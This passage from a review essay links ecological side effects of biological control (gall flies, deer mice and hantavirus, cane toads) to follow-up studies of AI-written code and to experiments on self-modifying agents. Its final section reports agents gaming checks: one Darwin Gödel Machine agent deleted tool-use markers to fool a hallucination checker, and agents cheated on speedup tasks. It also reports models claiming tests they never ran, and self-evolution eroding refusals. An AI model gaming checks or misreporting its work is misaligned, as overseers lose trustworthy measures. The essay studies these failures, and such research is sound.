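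The flies reduced the number of seeds, but knapweed was producing more than it needed to maintain its population, so it kept spreading. *Mitigating Exotic Impacts* (Pearson and Fletcher, 2008) reports that, with so many plants to live on, the flies became hundreds to thousands of times as dense as in their native range. Their larvae stay in the seed heads from September to June, which gives deer mice plenty to eat in winter, when other food is scarce. Where knapweed was abundant, the larvae made up 85 per cent of the mice's winter diet.

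Deer mice are the main carriers of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that causes a lung disease fatal to more than a third of the people who develop it. Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, tested whether the flies had increased the number of infected mice. At each of eight sites in western Montana, they set out one trapping grid where knapweed was scarce and two where it was abundant. They trapped each grid for four days every spring from 2001 to 2003 and tested the mice's blood for antibodies to the virus.

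In 2002 and 2003, the grids with abundant knapweed had about twice as many mice as the other grids, and over three times as many mice with antibodies. The difference in infected mice over the whole study only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.049). The share of mice with antibodies was also higher on the grids with abundant knapweed, but not significantly so (*P* = 0.065). Most of the increase in infected mice therefore came from the increase in the total number of mice.

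A drought helped to separate the effects of the flies and the plants. In spring 2000, many knapweed plants failed to flower, and the number of larvae fell by 70 per cent. Knapweed covered about as much ground in 2001 as in the next two years, but in spring 2001 mice were no more common where it was abundant than where it was scarce. This suggests that mouse numbers had increased because the mice ate the larvae. The difference in infected mice between areas with abundant and scarce knapweed also seemed smaller that year, but the change between years was not statistically significant, so the evidence for an effect on the virus is weaker than the evidence for an effect on mouse numbers.

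An experiment gave similar results for the mice. In May 2000, Pearson and Fletcher had a helicopter spray herbicide on half of each of four plots, killing nearly all the knapweed there and so removing the flies. The sprayed and unsprayed areas had similar numbers of mice beforehand, but afterwards the sprayed areas had about half as many as the unsprayed ones, mainly because fewer mice survived. Only 4 per cent of the mice crossed between the areas, so movement could explain little of the difference. The herbicide also changed the vegetation, but deer mice usually do well on disturbed ground, and their other insect food was about as plentiful in both areas.

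Neither study measured human infections. A positive blood test shows that a mouse was exposed to the virus at some time, and having many more such mice may not lead to more sick people. The flies plausibly raised the risk, especially because knapweed often grows thickly near houses, but the size of the increase is unknown.

The extra mice also ate more seeds of native plants. Ecologists call this apparent competition, in which one food source supports more predators, which then eat more of another (Taylor and Snyder). Spraying herbicide reduced the seed-eating, but *Weed-Biocontrol Insects Reduce Native-Plant Recruitment Through Second-Order Apparent Competition* (Pearson and Callaway, 2008) found that the herbicide harmed native seedlings more than the drop in mouse numbers helped them.

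The cane toad did much of its damage more directly. In 1935, entomologists brought toads from Hawai'i to Queensland to eat the beetles whose grubs damage sugar cane, and released the toads after very little testing. The toads failed to control the beetles and spread across much of northern Australia, where they poison quolls, goannas and snakes that try to eat them. Researchers could have discovered the poisoning beforehand by offering toads to a few captive predators. A similar trial with gall flies would not have revealed the harm the flies cause, because the mice thrive on them.

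Revive & Restore's *A Focus On “Intended Consequences” To Drive Conservation Action* argues that the cane toad is a misleading example for conservation because the toads were introduced for commercial reasons. The group promotes conservation interventions and reports that they rarely cause unintended harm. The lack of testing seems to matter more than the motive, since the toads would have been just as poisonous if a conservation agency had released them.

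### Why indirect effects escape testing

A direct effect involves two species, so researchers can test for it by putting both in a cage. If an agent might affect 30 other species, they need 30 such trials. But there are 30 × 29, or 870, possible routes from the agent to one species through another, and 24,360 through two others. Most of these routes don't exist, because most species hardly affect one another. Even if every species strongly affected only four others, there would be four direct effects, about 16 indirect effects through one other species, and about 64 through two.

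The effects also depend on how many of each species there are. A few gall flies in a cage would not feed a mouse through the winter. To foresee the problem, researchers would have had to predict that the flies would multiply enormously without controlling the knapweed.

Pearson and Callaway (2003), in *Indirect effects of host-specific biological control agents*, thought the main danger was an agent that survives without suppressing its host, because it can become a large new food supply for other animals. An agent that does suppress its host will run out of food and become scarce itself. Pearson and Callaway therefore wanted researchers to consider an agent's effectiveness as carefully as its diet. That is sensible, but effectiveness is hard to judge in advance. The gall flies reduced seed production, so a trial that counted only seeds would have made them look effective.

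A fly released in 1996 to eat the seeds of bitou bush, a coastal weed, may also help the plant make seeds. Australian researchers Gross, Whitehead and colleagues (2017), in *Unsuccessful introduced biocontrol agents can act as pollinators of invasive weeds*, filmed the flowers and found that the fly made 52 per cent of pollinator visits. Bitou bush needs pollen from another plant to set seed. More flowers set fruit where the flies were most common, but the researchers compared only three wild populations. Other insects also pollinate the plant, and the comparison doesn't show whether the flies help it more than they harm it.

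Researchers dispute how far these findings apply to other kinds of biological control. *Biological control and indirect effects* (2004) objected that Pearson and Callaway had generalised too far. According to Pearson and Callaway's reply, *Response to Thomas et al* (2004), one objection was that food subsidies of this kind don't occur when the pest is an insect or other invertebrate. The knapweed studies can't settle that, because their target pest is a plant. But *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) includes both harmful and helpful food-web effects among the known impacts of agents released against insects, so these releases can also have indirect effects.

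Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can predict these effects. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016), in *Exotic biological control agents*, describe them as inherently unpredictable. *Evaluating unintended consequences of intentional species introductions and eradications* is more hopeful. It reviews 111 conservation projects, 36 per cent of which had unintended outcomes. Of those outcomes, 68 per cent were direct, 25 per cent came through simple indirect routes, and 7 per cent came through more complex ones. The review concludes that people could have predicted most of these outcomes with more formal checks.

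The 7 per cent figure is probably too low, because studies that examined more interactions found unintended outcomes more often. Complex effects are the easiest to overlook, but the gall flies' effect on mice was simple, and a researcher who had asked which animals eat insect larvae in winter might have thought of it. Estimating how much the mouse population would grow would have been much harder.

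Food-web models offer a systematic way to ask such questions. Researchers list the species that might matter, rate each interaction as strong, medium or weak, and calculate which populations should rise or fall after a release. *Preventing a series of unfortunate events* (Clark-Wolf, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on the introduction of lake trout to Yellowstone Lake. The model predicted the direction of the documented changes relatively well, even with little information about the lake. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one lake, where researchers already knew what had happened. A model also can't show the effect of a species that nobody thought to include.

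Monitoring a real release can reveal effects that nobody had listed, provided that people look beyond the target and its relatives. In Canada, researchers spent three years monitoring a weevil released against the weed houndstongue. The weevil also attacked a native relative of the weed, but the attacks didn't persist where the weed was absent, and a population model indicated that only the weed would decline. Such follow-up is uncommon, partly because funding tends to end once a pest is under control. It also happens after the agent has been released, so it may be more useful for informing later decisions than for reversing this one.

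### What a run of harmless trials can prove

Even a long series of trials without harm leaves some risk. If each trial has a probability *p* of showing harm, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

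Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials with no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Trials with no harm | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
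| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the true rate were above this limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on the base rate, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

Hinz and colleagues found no attacks on other plants by any of the ten mite species released against weeds. The rate for all agents was 13 per cent, but ten species are too few to show that mites are safer. The true rate for mites could be as high as 26 per cent, and if mites were as risky as other agents, all ten would still have clean records about a quarter of the time.

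The rule also requires independent trials, and beetles in the same cage are not independent. They share one plant, one temperature and one week of the year, and they may come from the same population. If the plant is too old to eat, a hundred beetles in the cage will all leave it alone for that reason. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of beetles by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number in each cage and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a cage are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.2, a hundred beetles in one cage count as about five independent trials. In ten cages of ten, they count as about 36, which lowers the upper limit from about 46 to 8 per cent.

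Repeating a software test can add even less evidence. If the agent's log-shortening script always gives the same output for the same input, an engineer who runs it 300 times on the same file learns no more about other files than from running it once.

Adding cages reduces the problem of shared conditions only if the conditions differ between cages. If every cage keeps out the weed's pollen, the trials can't show that pollen makes a beetle eat sunflowers, however many cages there are. Similarly, thousands of cages containing only flies and plants would show nothing about mice. The 3/*n* limit applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled.

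Field sites include the mice, the weather and the neighbouring plants, but each site is expensive, and the insects within it share the same surroundings. Pearson and Callaway's eight sites in Montana covered more than 5,000 square kilometres. If researchers watched a new agent at eight such sites and saw no harm at any, the agent could still be harmful at up to 31 per cent of similar sites.

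## Follow-up studies of AI-written code

A code repository stores a project's files and every commit, which is a saved set of changes with a date and usually an author's name. Researchers can find the commits that AI systems wrote and check months later what happened to them, much as Daehler used Lyon's planting records in Hawai'i. These records are far more detailed than a herbarium's, but for AI-written code they cover only a year or two.

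### Finding the AI-written commits

Many AI coding agents leave a signature in the commits they make. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) searched for four kinds: the account that uploaded the commit, the author's name, the author's email address, and a line in the commit message crediting an AI tool as co-author. They checked 100 of the commits identified this way by hand. One had disappeared along with its repository, and they had identified the other 99 correctly.

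Missing AI-written commits is a bigger problem than mislabelling human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, up to late 2025. Only 3 per cent listed the agent's own email address as author, and most of the rest were identified by signatures in commit messages. The search found only 843 commits by OpenAI's agent Codex, although AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, lists 814,522 pull requests from Codex. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which erases the agent's name. By contrast, AIDev lists only 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code. Studies that start from pull requests therefore cover largely different agents from studies that start from commits.

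A signature doesn't prove that the agent wrote everything, either. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 accepted pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 89 per cent of them, but in about a quarter of those a person had made some too. In another 6 per cent, a person had made all the substantive changes. Code counted as human-written can also include AI-written code, since developers can paste it in without mentioning it. If both groups are mixed, a real difference between AI-written and human-written code will look smaller than it is.

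### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu and colleagues studied whether developers fix the problems that AI-written code introduces. They began with 587,118 repositories with some sign of AI use, dropped those with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and ended with 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories. The commits came from GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

They then ran static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, on each file before and after the commit. They counted a warning as new if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 new issues, of which 89.3 per cent were maintainability problems, which programmers call code smells. Typical examples are an unused variable and an instruction to ignore every error. Another 6.0 per cent were correctness problems, which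 can make a program fail, and 4.7 per cent were security problems.

About 9 per cent of the AI-written commits introduced at least one issue. The share ranged from 7.5 per cent for Copilot to 14.8 per cent for Gemini, though developers may give the tools different kinds of work. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, and about three security problems for every two they fixed.

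The totals overstate the number of independent mistakes. All 28,931 correctness problems came from 1,650 commits, about one in 180, with an average of 17 or 18 problems in each. Most of the problems were undefined names, and a single forgotten definition can trigger a warning on every line that uses the name.

Finally, Liu and colleagues looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7 per cent) were still there.

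Developers did eventually fix one such mistake in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites. Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks, had added a line that passed a value called "cache" from one function to another, but the first function never defined "cache". Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the mistake could go unnoticed until somebody called that function and got an error. The maintainer removed the undefined name 42 days later. A single test that called the function would have exposed the mistake.

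Some of the other examples are more like sleeper weeds. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool. The request works as long as the remote server replies, but otherwise the program may wait forever. The line was still in the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked. In another project, Copilot wrote a command that would become dangerous only if a later change let outsiders supply part of it, much as a garden fig can spread by seed only once its pollinating wasp arrives. A developer removed the flaw before that happened.

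### What the surviving warnings mean

A surviving warning may be harmless. An unused variable can stay in a program for ten years without affecting anyone, and some warnings are wrong. Liu and colleagues inspected 99 issues by hand and found that 14 were not real problems.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether their method could tell which issues had survived. Their published error rates imply that it missed 9 of the 48 issues still in the code and wrongly reported 6 of the 51 that had gone. If the same error rates applied to all 464,900 issues, false reports would outnumber missed issues because most issues had gone, and the true share still present would be nearer 16 per cent than 23. This correction is rough because the sample was small and had about twice the proportion of surviving issues as the full set. Liu and colleagues expected their method to slightly undercount surviving issues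 instead, since it counted an issue as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the whole file.

The age of the commits is a more serious limitation.

| Age of the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

About half the commits were less than three months old, and only 6 per cent were more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the oldest group should have a far smaller share left than the youngest, but the shares are nearly the same. That suggests developers fix most issues early or not at all, although the groups may also differ in their projects and tools. The table covers too short a period to show whether the remaining issues will do damage later, just as a short trial can't show that a plant is safe if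 its lag lasts decades.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately left out a comparison with human-written code, because they couldn't find commits that were reliably free of AI help. Earlier research they cite found that people leave code smells in place for a long time too, so readers can't tell from this study whether 22.7 per cent is high.

### Comparisons with human-written code

Studies that compare AI-written and human-written code have reached different results. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 508 files created by AI agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories over the same period, and followed each file for at least six months. In the first month, developers changed the AI-written files about half as often as the human-written ones, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the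 whole study, the AI-written files received 1,543 later commits and the human-written files 1,695. The difference was proportionally larger for bug fixes, with 181 to the AI-written files and 284 to the human-written ones.

This is good evidence that AI-written files don't need constant repair, but weaker evidence that they are better. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid changing code they find hard to understand, and that some files may rarely run. If nobody had called the broken function in Firecrawl, its file would have looked stable.

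Khosravani and Mockus measured how often developers reverted, or undid, a commit. Developers reverted 1.1 per cent of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6 per cent of human commits. The rate was also lower for Aider, another coding tool, than for people (0.17 against 0.90 per cent), but higher for the agent OpenHands (1.38 against 1.03 per cent). Developers tend to revert a change when something goes wrong quickly and they know which commit to blame, so the rate is weak evidence about slow or indirect harm.

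They also found that bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after projects adopted Claude Code. The share rose in 18 of 20 projects, with a median increase of 9.9 percentage points. This could mean that Claude Code introduced more bugs, or that developers used it to fix old ones. The second explanation has more support, because 55 per cent of Claude Code's own commits were bug fixes, compared with 42 per cent of human commits in the same projects. If Claude Code were causing the bugs, its commits should often come just before a human bug fix in the same file, but they did so only a third as often as their share of all commits would predict. Khosravani and Mockus consider this their weakest evidence, because their data lacked many recent commits. Claude Code's oldest commits were also only about eight months old, so the data would have missed bugs that take longer to appear.

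Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months. Developers changed or deleted AI-written and human lines at similar rates overall, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to AI-written lines at a 46 per cent higher rate. AI-written commits also introduced more security weaknesses. Maintenance work on AI-written code was about 6 per cent higher for every 10 percentage point increase in the share of changes a project accepted without review. This association doesn't prove that review would have prevented the work, since projects that review more of their changes probably differ in other ways too.

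A stricter test counts only later fixes that repair the change in question. For each pull request, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for fixes merged within 30 days that touched at least one of the same files. People and a language model judged whether each fix corrected something the earlier pull request had introduced. Over the same period, 3.68 per cent of agents' pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34 per cent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

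The 3.68 per cent figure is one of the few base-rate estimates for AI-made changes. It covers only mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed within a month, and most of these probably did little damage, so it is not a base rate for serious harm. The difference between agents and people may also partly reflect how easy it is to request a fix. For 70 per cent of the fixes to agents' work, the author was the agent that wrote the original change, and a team with an agent may fix small faults that another team would leave.

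The gap between AI-written and other code can also depend on how long researchers track the code. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified AI-written code by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched it with older code from the same projects. Commits containing AI-written code needed about as many follow-up changes as the others after seven days, but more after 30 and 90 days. A small number of commits accounted for much of the extra work. The AI-written code triggered fewer static-analysis warnings per thousand lines, 10.0 against 13.6, but the rates of high-risk warnings were almost equal. It therefore mainly had fewer minor problems, which helps explain why Xia and Miller could find a less favourable result on security.

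In all these studies, agents and people may have been doing different jobs. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to remove that difference by giving agents problems that developers solved before 2021 and comparing the two solutions. They will also estimate how technical debt, the future work that a quick solution creates, would have built up over successive releases if agents had written the fixes. The study is a registered report, which sets out the methods before the researchers collect results, so it has no findings yet. Its estimate will assume that the effects of separate fixes simply add up, so it would miss harm that arises when one change makes another dangerous.

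### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

| Study | What the researchers counted | Follow-up | AI-written code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | Changes to whole files | 6 months or more | Fewer changes and fewer bug fixes |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits | Up to about 8 months | Fewer for Claude Code and Aider, more for OpenHands |
| Xia and Miller | Changes to each line | Up to 13 months | Similar overall, more corrective changes |
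| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Fixes checked by people or a model | 30 days | More fixes |
| Mao and colleagues | Later changes to the same code | 90 days | Similar at 7 days, more by 30 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Changes to each line | 5 months or more | Later changes, if every pull request counts equally |

The condition in the last row makes a large difference. Rahman and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary project in which people submit 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that are reformatted a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that are never changed. Developers therefore soon changed 91 per cent of the lines but only 1 per cent of the pull requests. In the real data, developers changed agents' lines at a rate 17 per cent lower than that for human lines when each pull request had equal weight, but the difference was not statistically significant when each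 line had equal weight.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how far such choices could explain the disagreements between studies. They analysed their data in 88 ways, varying decisions such as what counts as a change and whether to compare code only within the same project. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, almost every analysis pointed to developers changing the agents' code later than human code.

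When the analyses treated every line as independent, developers seemed to change Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But one commit often changes thousands of lines in a project together. After the researchers allowed for this, only three comparisons still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

Deciding why somebody changed a line is harder still. Many researchers sort commits by keywords in their messages, but Rahman and colleagues found in their first study that this can give badly wrong results. A rule that looked for "auth", as in "authentication", also matched "Co-authored-by", the phrase agents use to sign their commits. As a result, developers seemed to do much more preventive work, such as security changes, on agents' code than on human code. Matching only whole words removed nearly all of the difference.

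Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes may depend on how they classified commits, since they relied mainly on keywords and used a language model only for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the classification method. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller's classifier did much better in their own check, where it agreed closely with one author on 100 commits, so the finding may still be right for their data, but the study needs to be repeated with better labels.

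Two other findings appear to conflict because they count different changes. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83 per cent of the later commits to AI-written files, a figure that covers every kind of change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents mostly fixed their own work, but they counted only confirmed fixes that arrived as pull requests.

Repository studies also miss errors that are caught before an agent commits its code. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, kept full records while Claude wrote a 21,000-line program and its tests, with no human-written code. In 14.3 per cent of the episodes in which Claude generated code, the tests caught a real error before Claude committed it. The same agent could therefore leave far more faults in the committed code of a project with poor tests. The 14.3 per cent figure comes from one program, though, and could differ a lot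 elsewhere.

The studies provide little evidence that AI-written code soon breaks, but they also don't show that it is safer than human code. The differences are mostly moderate, with some favoring AI-written code and others favoring human code. Three of the six comparisons in the table use AIDev, so they are less independent than they look.

### How long software flaws stay hidden

An unnoticed flaw leads to no fix or revert, so most of these measures miss it. Studies of ordinary software show how long security flaws can last. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from the first release of a package containing a flaw to the first release without it. The average ranged from 847 to 1,473 days, or about two to four years, depending on the package collection. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an average of 511 days from a 2021 study of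 JavaScript projects.

These lifetimes include the time developers took to repair a flaw after learning of it, which was probably short. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found a median of 34 days from the report of a flaw to a patch. Subtracting this median from the average lifetime would be misleading, because they are different measures and come from different software. But the two figures suggest that most flaws spend far longer undiscovered than awaiting repair. More exact figures would require the date of discovery, which software vendors seldom publish, according to earlier work described in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026).

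*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined security fixes to the Linux operating system that did not fully solve the problem. Developers usually noticed within 50 to 200 days, but one fix contained a spelling error that leaked data, and nobody found it for 1,564 days. The study reports that the delays have become shorter over the years and presents this as a sign that incomplete fixes are now easier to find. That may be true, but delays in recent cases would look short in any event, as they did for recently planted trees around Berlin.

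If hidden flaws were found at a constant rate and lasted 847 days on average, three months of monitoring would reveal only about 10 per cent of them. The real share could be lower, because the published averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. AI-written code may have different kinds of flaws that last for more or less time, but no follow-up study has run long enough to measure their lifetimes.

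The four studies of lifetimes and repair times appeared in 2025, so they cannot show how AI tools that search for flaws affected these delays in 2026. Such tools could shorten the delay for new code by examining it soon after release. In old code, they would at first raise the average recorded lifetime, because each flaw they found would enter the records at its full age. A rising average might therefore mean that people were clearing the backlog of old flaws.

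A ten-year study of the agents in AIDev would give much better evidence about delayed harm, but few people would still be using those agents by the time it ended. The agents submitted their pull requests by the end of July 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models behind them. Ecologists hardly face this problem, because a shrub species that Lyon planted in 1920 is much the same today.

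### Outages after AI-assisted changes

Reports of actual damage are less systematic, and companies often dispute the cause. Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, one lasted six hours and kept customers from paying, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

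Amazon rejected that explanation, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause had nothing to do with AI (Fortune, 2026). The internal documents and the public statement differ on how much AI was involved, and outsiders can't check either. The case is reasonable evidence that people inside Amazon were worried about AI-assisted changes, but it doesn't establish that AI-written code took the site down.

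Amazon's own AI tools reportedly caused a separate 13-hour outage at its cloud computing business, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A senior employee described the outages as small but "entirely foreseeable". Managers had been pressing staff to use Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, with a target of 80 per cent weekly use.

A case at an Indian startup is more direct but poorly documented. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026) reports that a developer was fired after releasing AI-generated code that caused a major failure. The startup had strongly encouraged staff to use AI coding tools and supervised the work too little. The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't name the company.

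Fast, visible failures like these are the easiest to connect to a recent change. The agent's shortened test log could cause a delayed fault, and engineers tracing that fault might never look at the script. A list of incidents blamed on AI would then leave the fault out.

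## Experiments with AI systems that modify themselves

An agent that shortens its own test log changes how it does every later job. Repository studies examine the code that agents deliver, so they reveal little about the changes agents make to themselves. Researchers study those changes in the laboratory, where they can let an agent rewrite itself many times and test every version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor

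In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model whose weights never change and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes it into its own program. The new version then tries 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. Any version that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

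After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real repair jobs from Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One new feature let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

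Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents. A rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded both, along with everything built on them.

The most serious fault appeared in a separate run. The language model sometimes reported tests it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to correct this itself. Their program put a marker in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. A hidden checker then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, which left the checker nothing to find. The runner-up scored 1.67 out of 2 and had made real progress on the problem, so a screen that released the top scorer would have chosen the wrong agent. Agents cheated in this way more often when they could read the checking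 code.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the part that decides what kind of change to try next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent rewrite that part too. Over 100 rounds, the agent's accuracy at predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from zero to 71 per cent. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A test on a new task, grading mathematics solutions, gives better evidence of progress. Within 50 rounds, the evolved change-proposing part produced a grader that was 63 per cent accurate, while the original typically made no progress.

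The logs also record a change that made the agent less accurate. One version matched 63 per cent of the conferences' decisions but rejected too many good papers. Later versions softened the instructions, and by generation 66 the agent was accepting 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52 per cent. In its notes, the agent attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair", and it wrote stricter criteria for the next version. The mistake was detected quickly because the loop measured accuracy. Damage to anything the loop didn't measure could have gone unnoticed for many generations.

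### Deciding which changes to keep

A self-modifying agent therefore needs its own screen. Weco AI, which makes an agent for AI research, tried a stricter screen on its own product. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a rewrite was kept only if it raised the agent's score on data the agent never saw. Over eight days, seven of 99 proposed rewrites passed. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that the company's staff had spent two years developing.

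It also cheated less, although nobody had selected for that. The researchers asked the agents to speed up small pieces of code, then put the results into full training programs to see whether the gain was real. The cheating rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human-developed agent. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run with only 38 test cases, in which the number of cases with cheating fell from about 21 to 12.

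The final agent repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one of them failed. This repair is the same kind of edit as the removal of the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, since both change how people measure the agent. A reviewer with a blanket rule for such edits would have either blocked the repair or allowed the cheat.

Noise can also make a useless rewrite look like an improvement. If each useless rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of beating the current agent by luck, 99 of them have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false success. Srikanth and colleagues warn that such a rewrite becomes the starting point for every later one. They also could not tell which parts of the final agent improve its performance and which are leftovers. One rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a lucky result, never changed its choice.

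In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a loop's own test gives the right answer. Their agents traded in simulated markets and saved what they learned as written skills, while the language model stayed the same. After each opportunity to update, the researchers tested every proposed skill on episodes that had played no part in the decision. They compared a lenient rule for accepting updates with one that required an update to improve results without harming earlier ones.

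| | Lenient rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own test agreed with the new episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the number of harmful updates, mainly because the loop accepted far fewer updates of any kind. They did not make the loop's own test better at predicting results on new episodes. Proposing four skills at a time instead of one produced better candidates, but the loop often failed to pick the best of them.

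In one part of the study, agents learned a skill and then made three updates on unrelated subjects. With a method called SkillOpt, performance on the first skill fell in 21 per cent of cases, slightly less often than for an agent that learned nothing. But when it fell, the average loss was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent that learned nothing. Someone who looked only at how often harm occurred would have thought the method safe, as with the one $200 million weed among 200.

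*DoppelVet* (2026) studied a loop in which every accepted update becomes the next program. Without vetting, the loop accepted harmful updates in 47 per cent of runs over ten generations. Safety declined at some point in 30 per cent of runs but was still lower at the end in only 8 per cent, apparently because later updates undid most of the damage. With DoppelVet's own vetting, the loop accepted harmful updates in fewer than 1 per cent of runs and still kept 90 per cent of safe updates. The vetting may work less well in other settings. Given one harmful and one safe case, it ranked them correctly 97 per cent of the time in one set of tests, but only 69 per cent of the time in another set involving tools for a retail business.

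### Side effects in models, memory, tools and workflows

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for misevolution, its term for harm that arises while an agent is improving at its work. It reports separate experiments on four things an agent can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow.

Some AI systems write their own practice problems and train on the answers. In one study, all the models tested became less safe after training this way, for example by complying with more harmful requests, even when the practice data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites before the training but clicked on them afterwards. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training.

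Memory had a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a large open model. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary programming tasks and wrote down strategies that had worked. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before these rounds to 54.4 per cent with its notes available. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material instead of rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

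The researchers also gave seven leading models short histories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. In over 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the customer or the employer. One medical agent advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the models did anything unsafe without the histories. But the researchers wrote the 40 cases to test for this problem, so 60 per cent is not the rate to expect in an ordinary clinic or shop.

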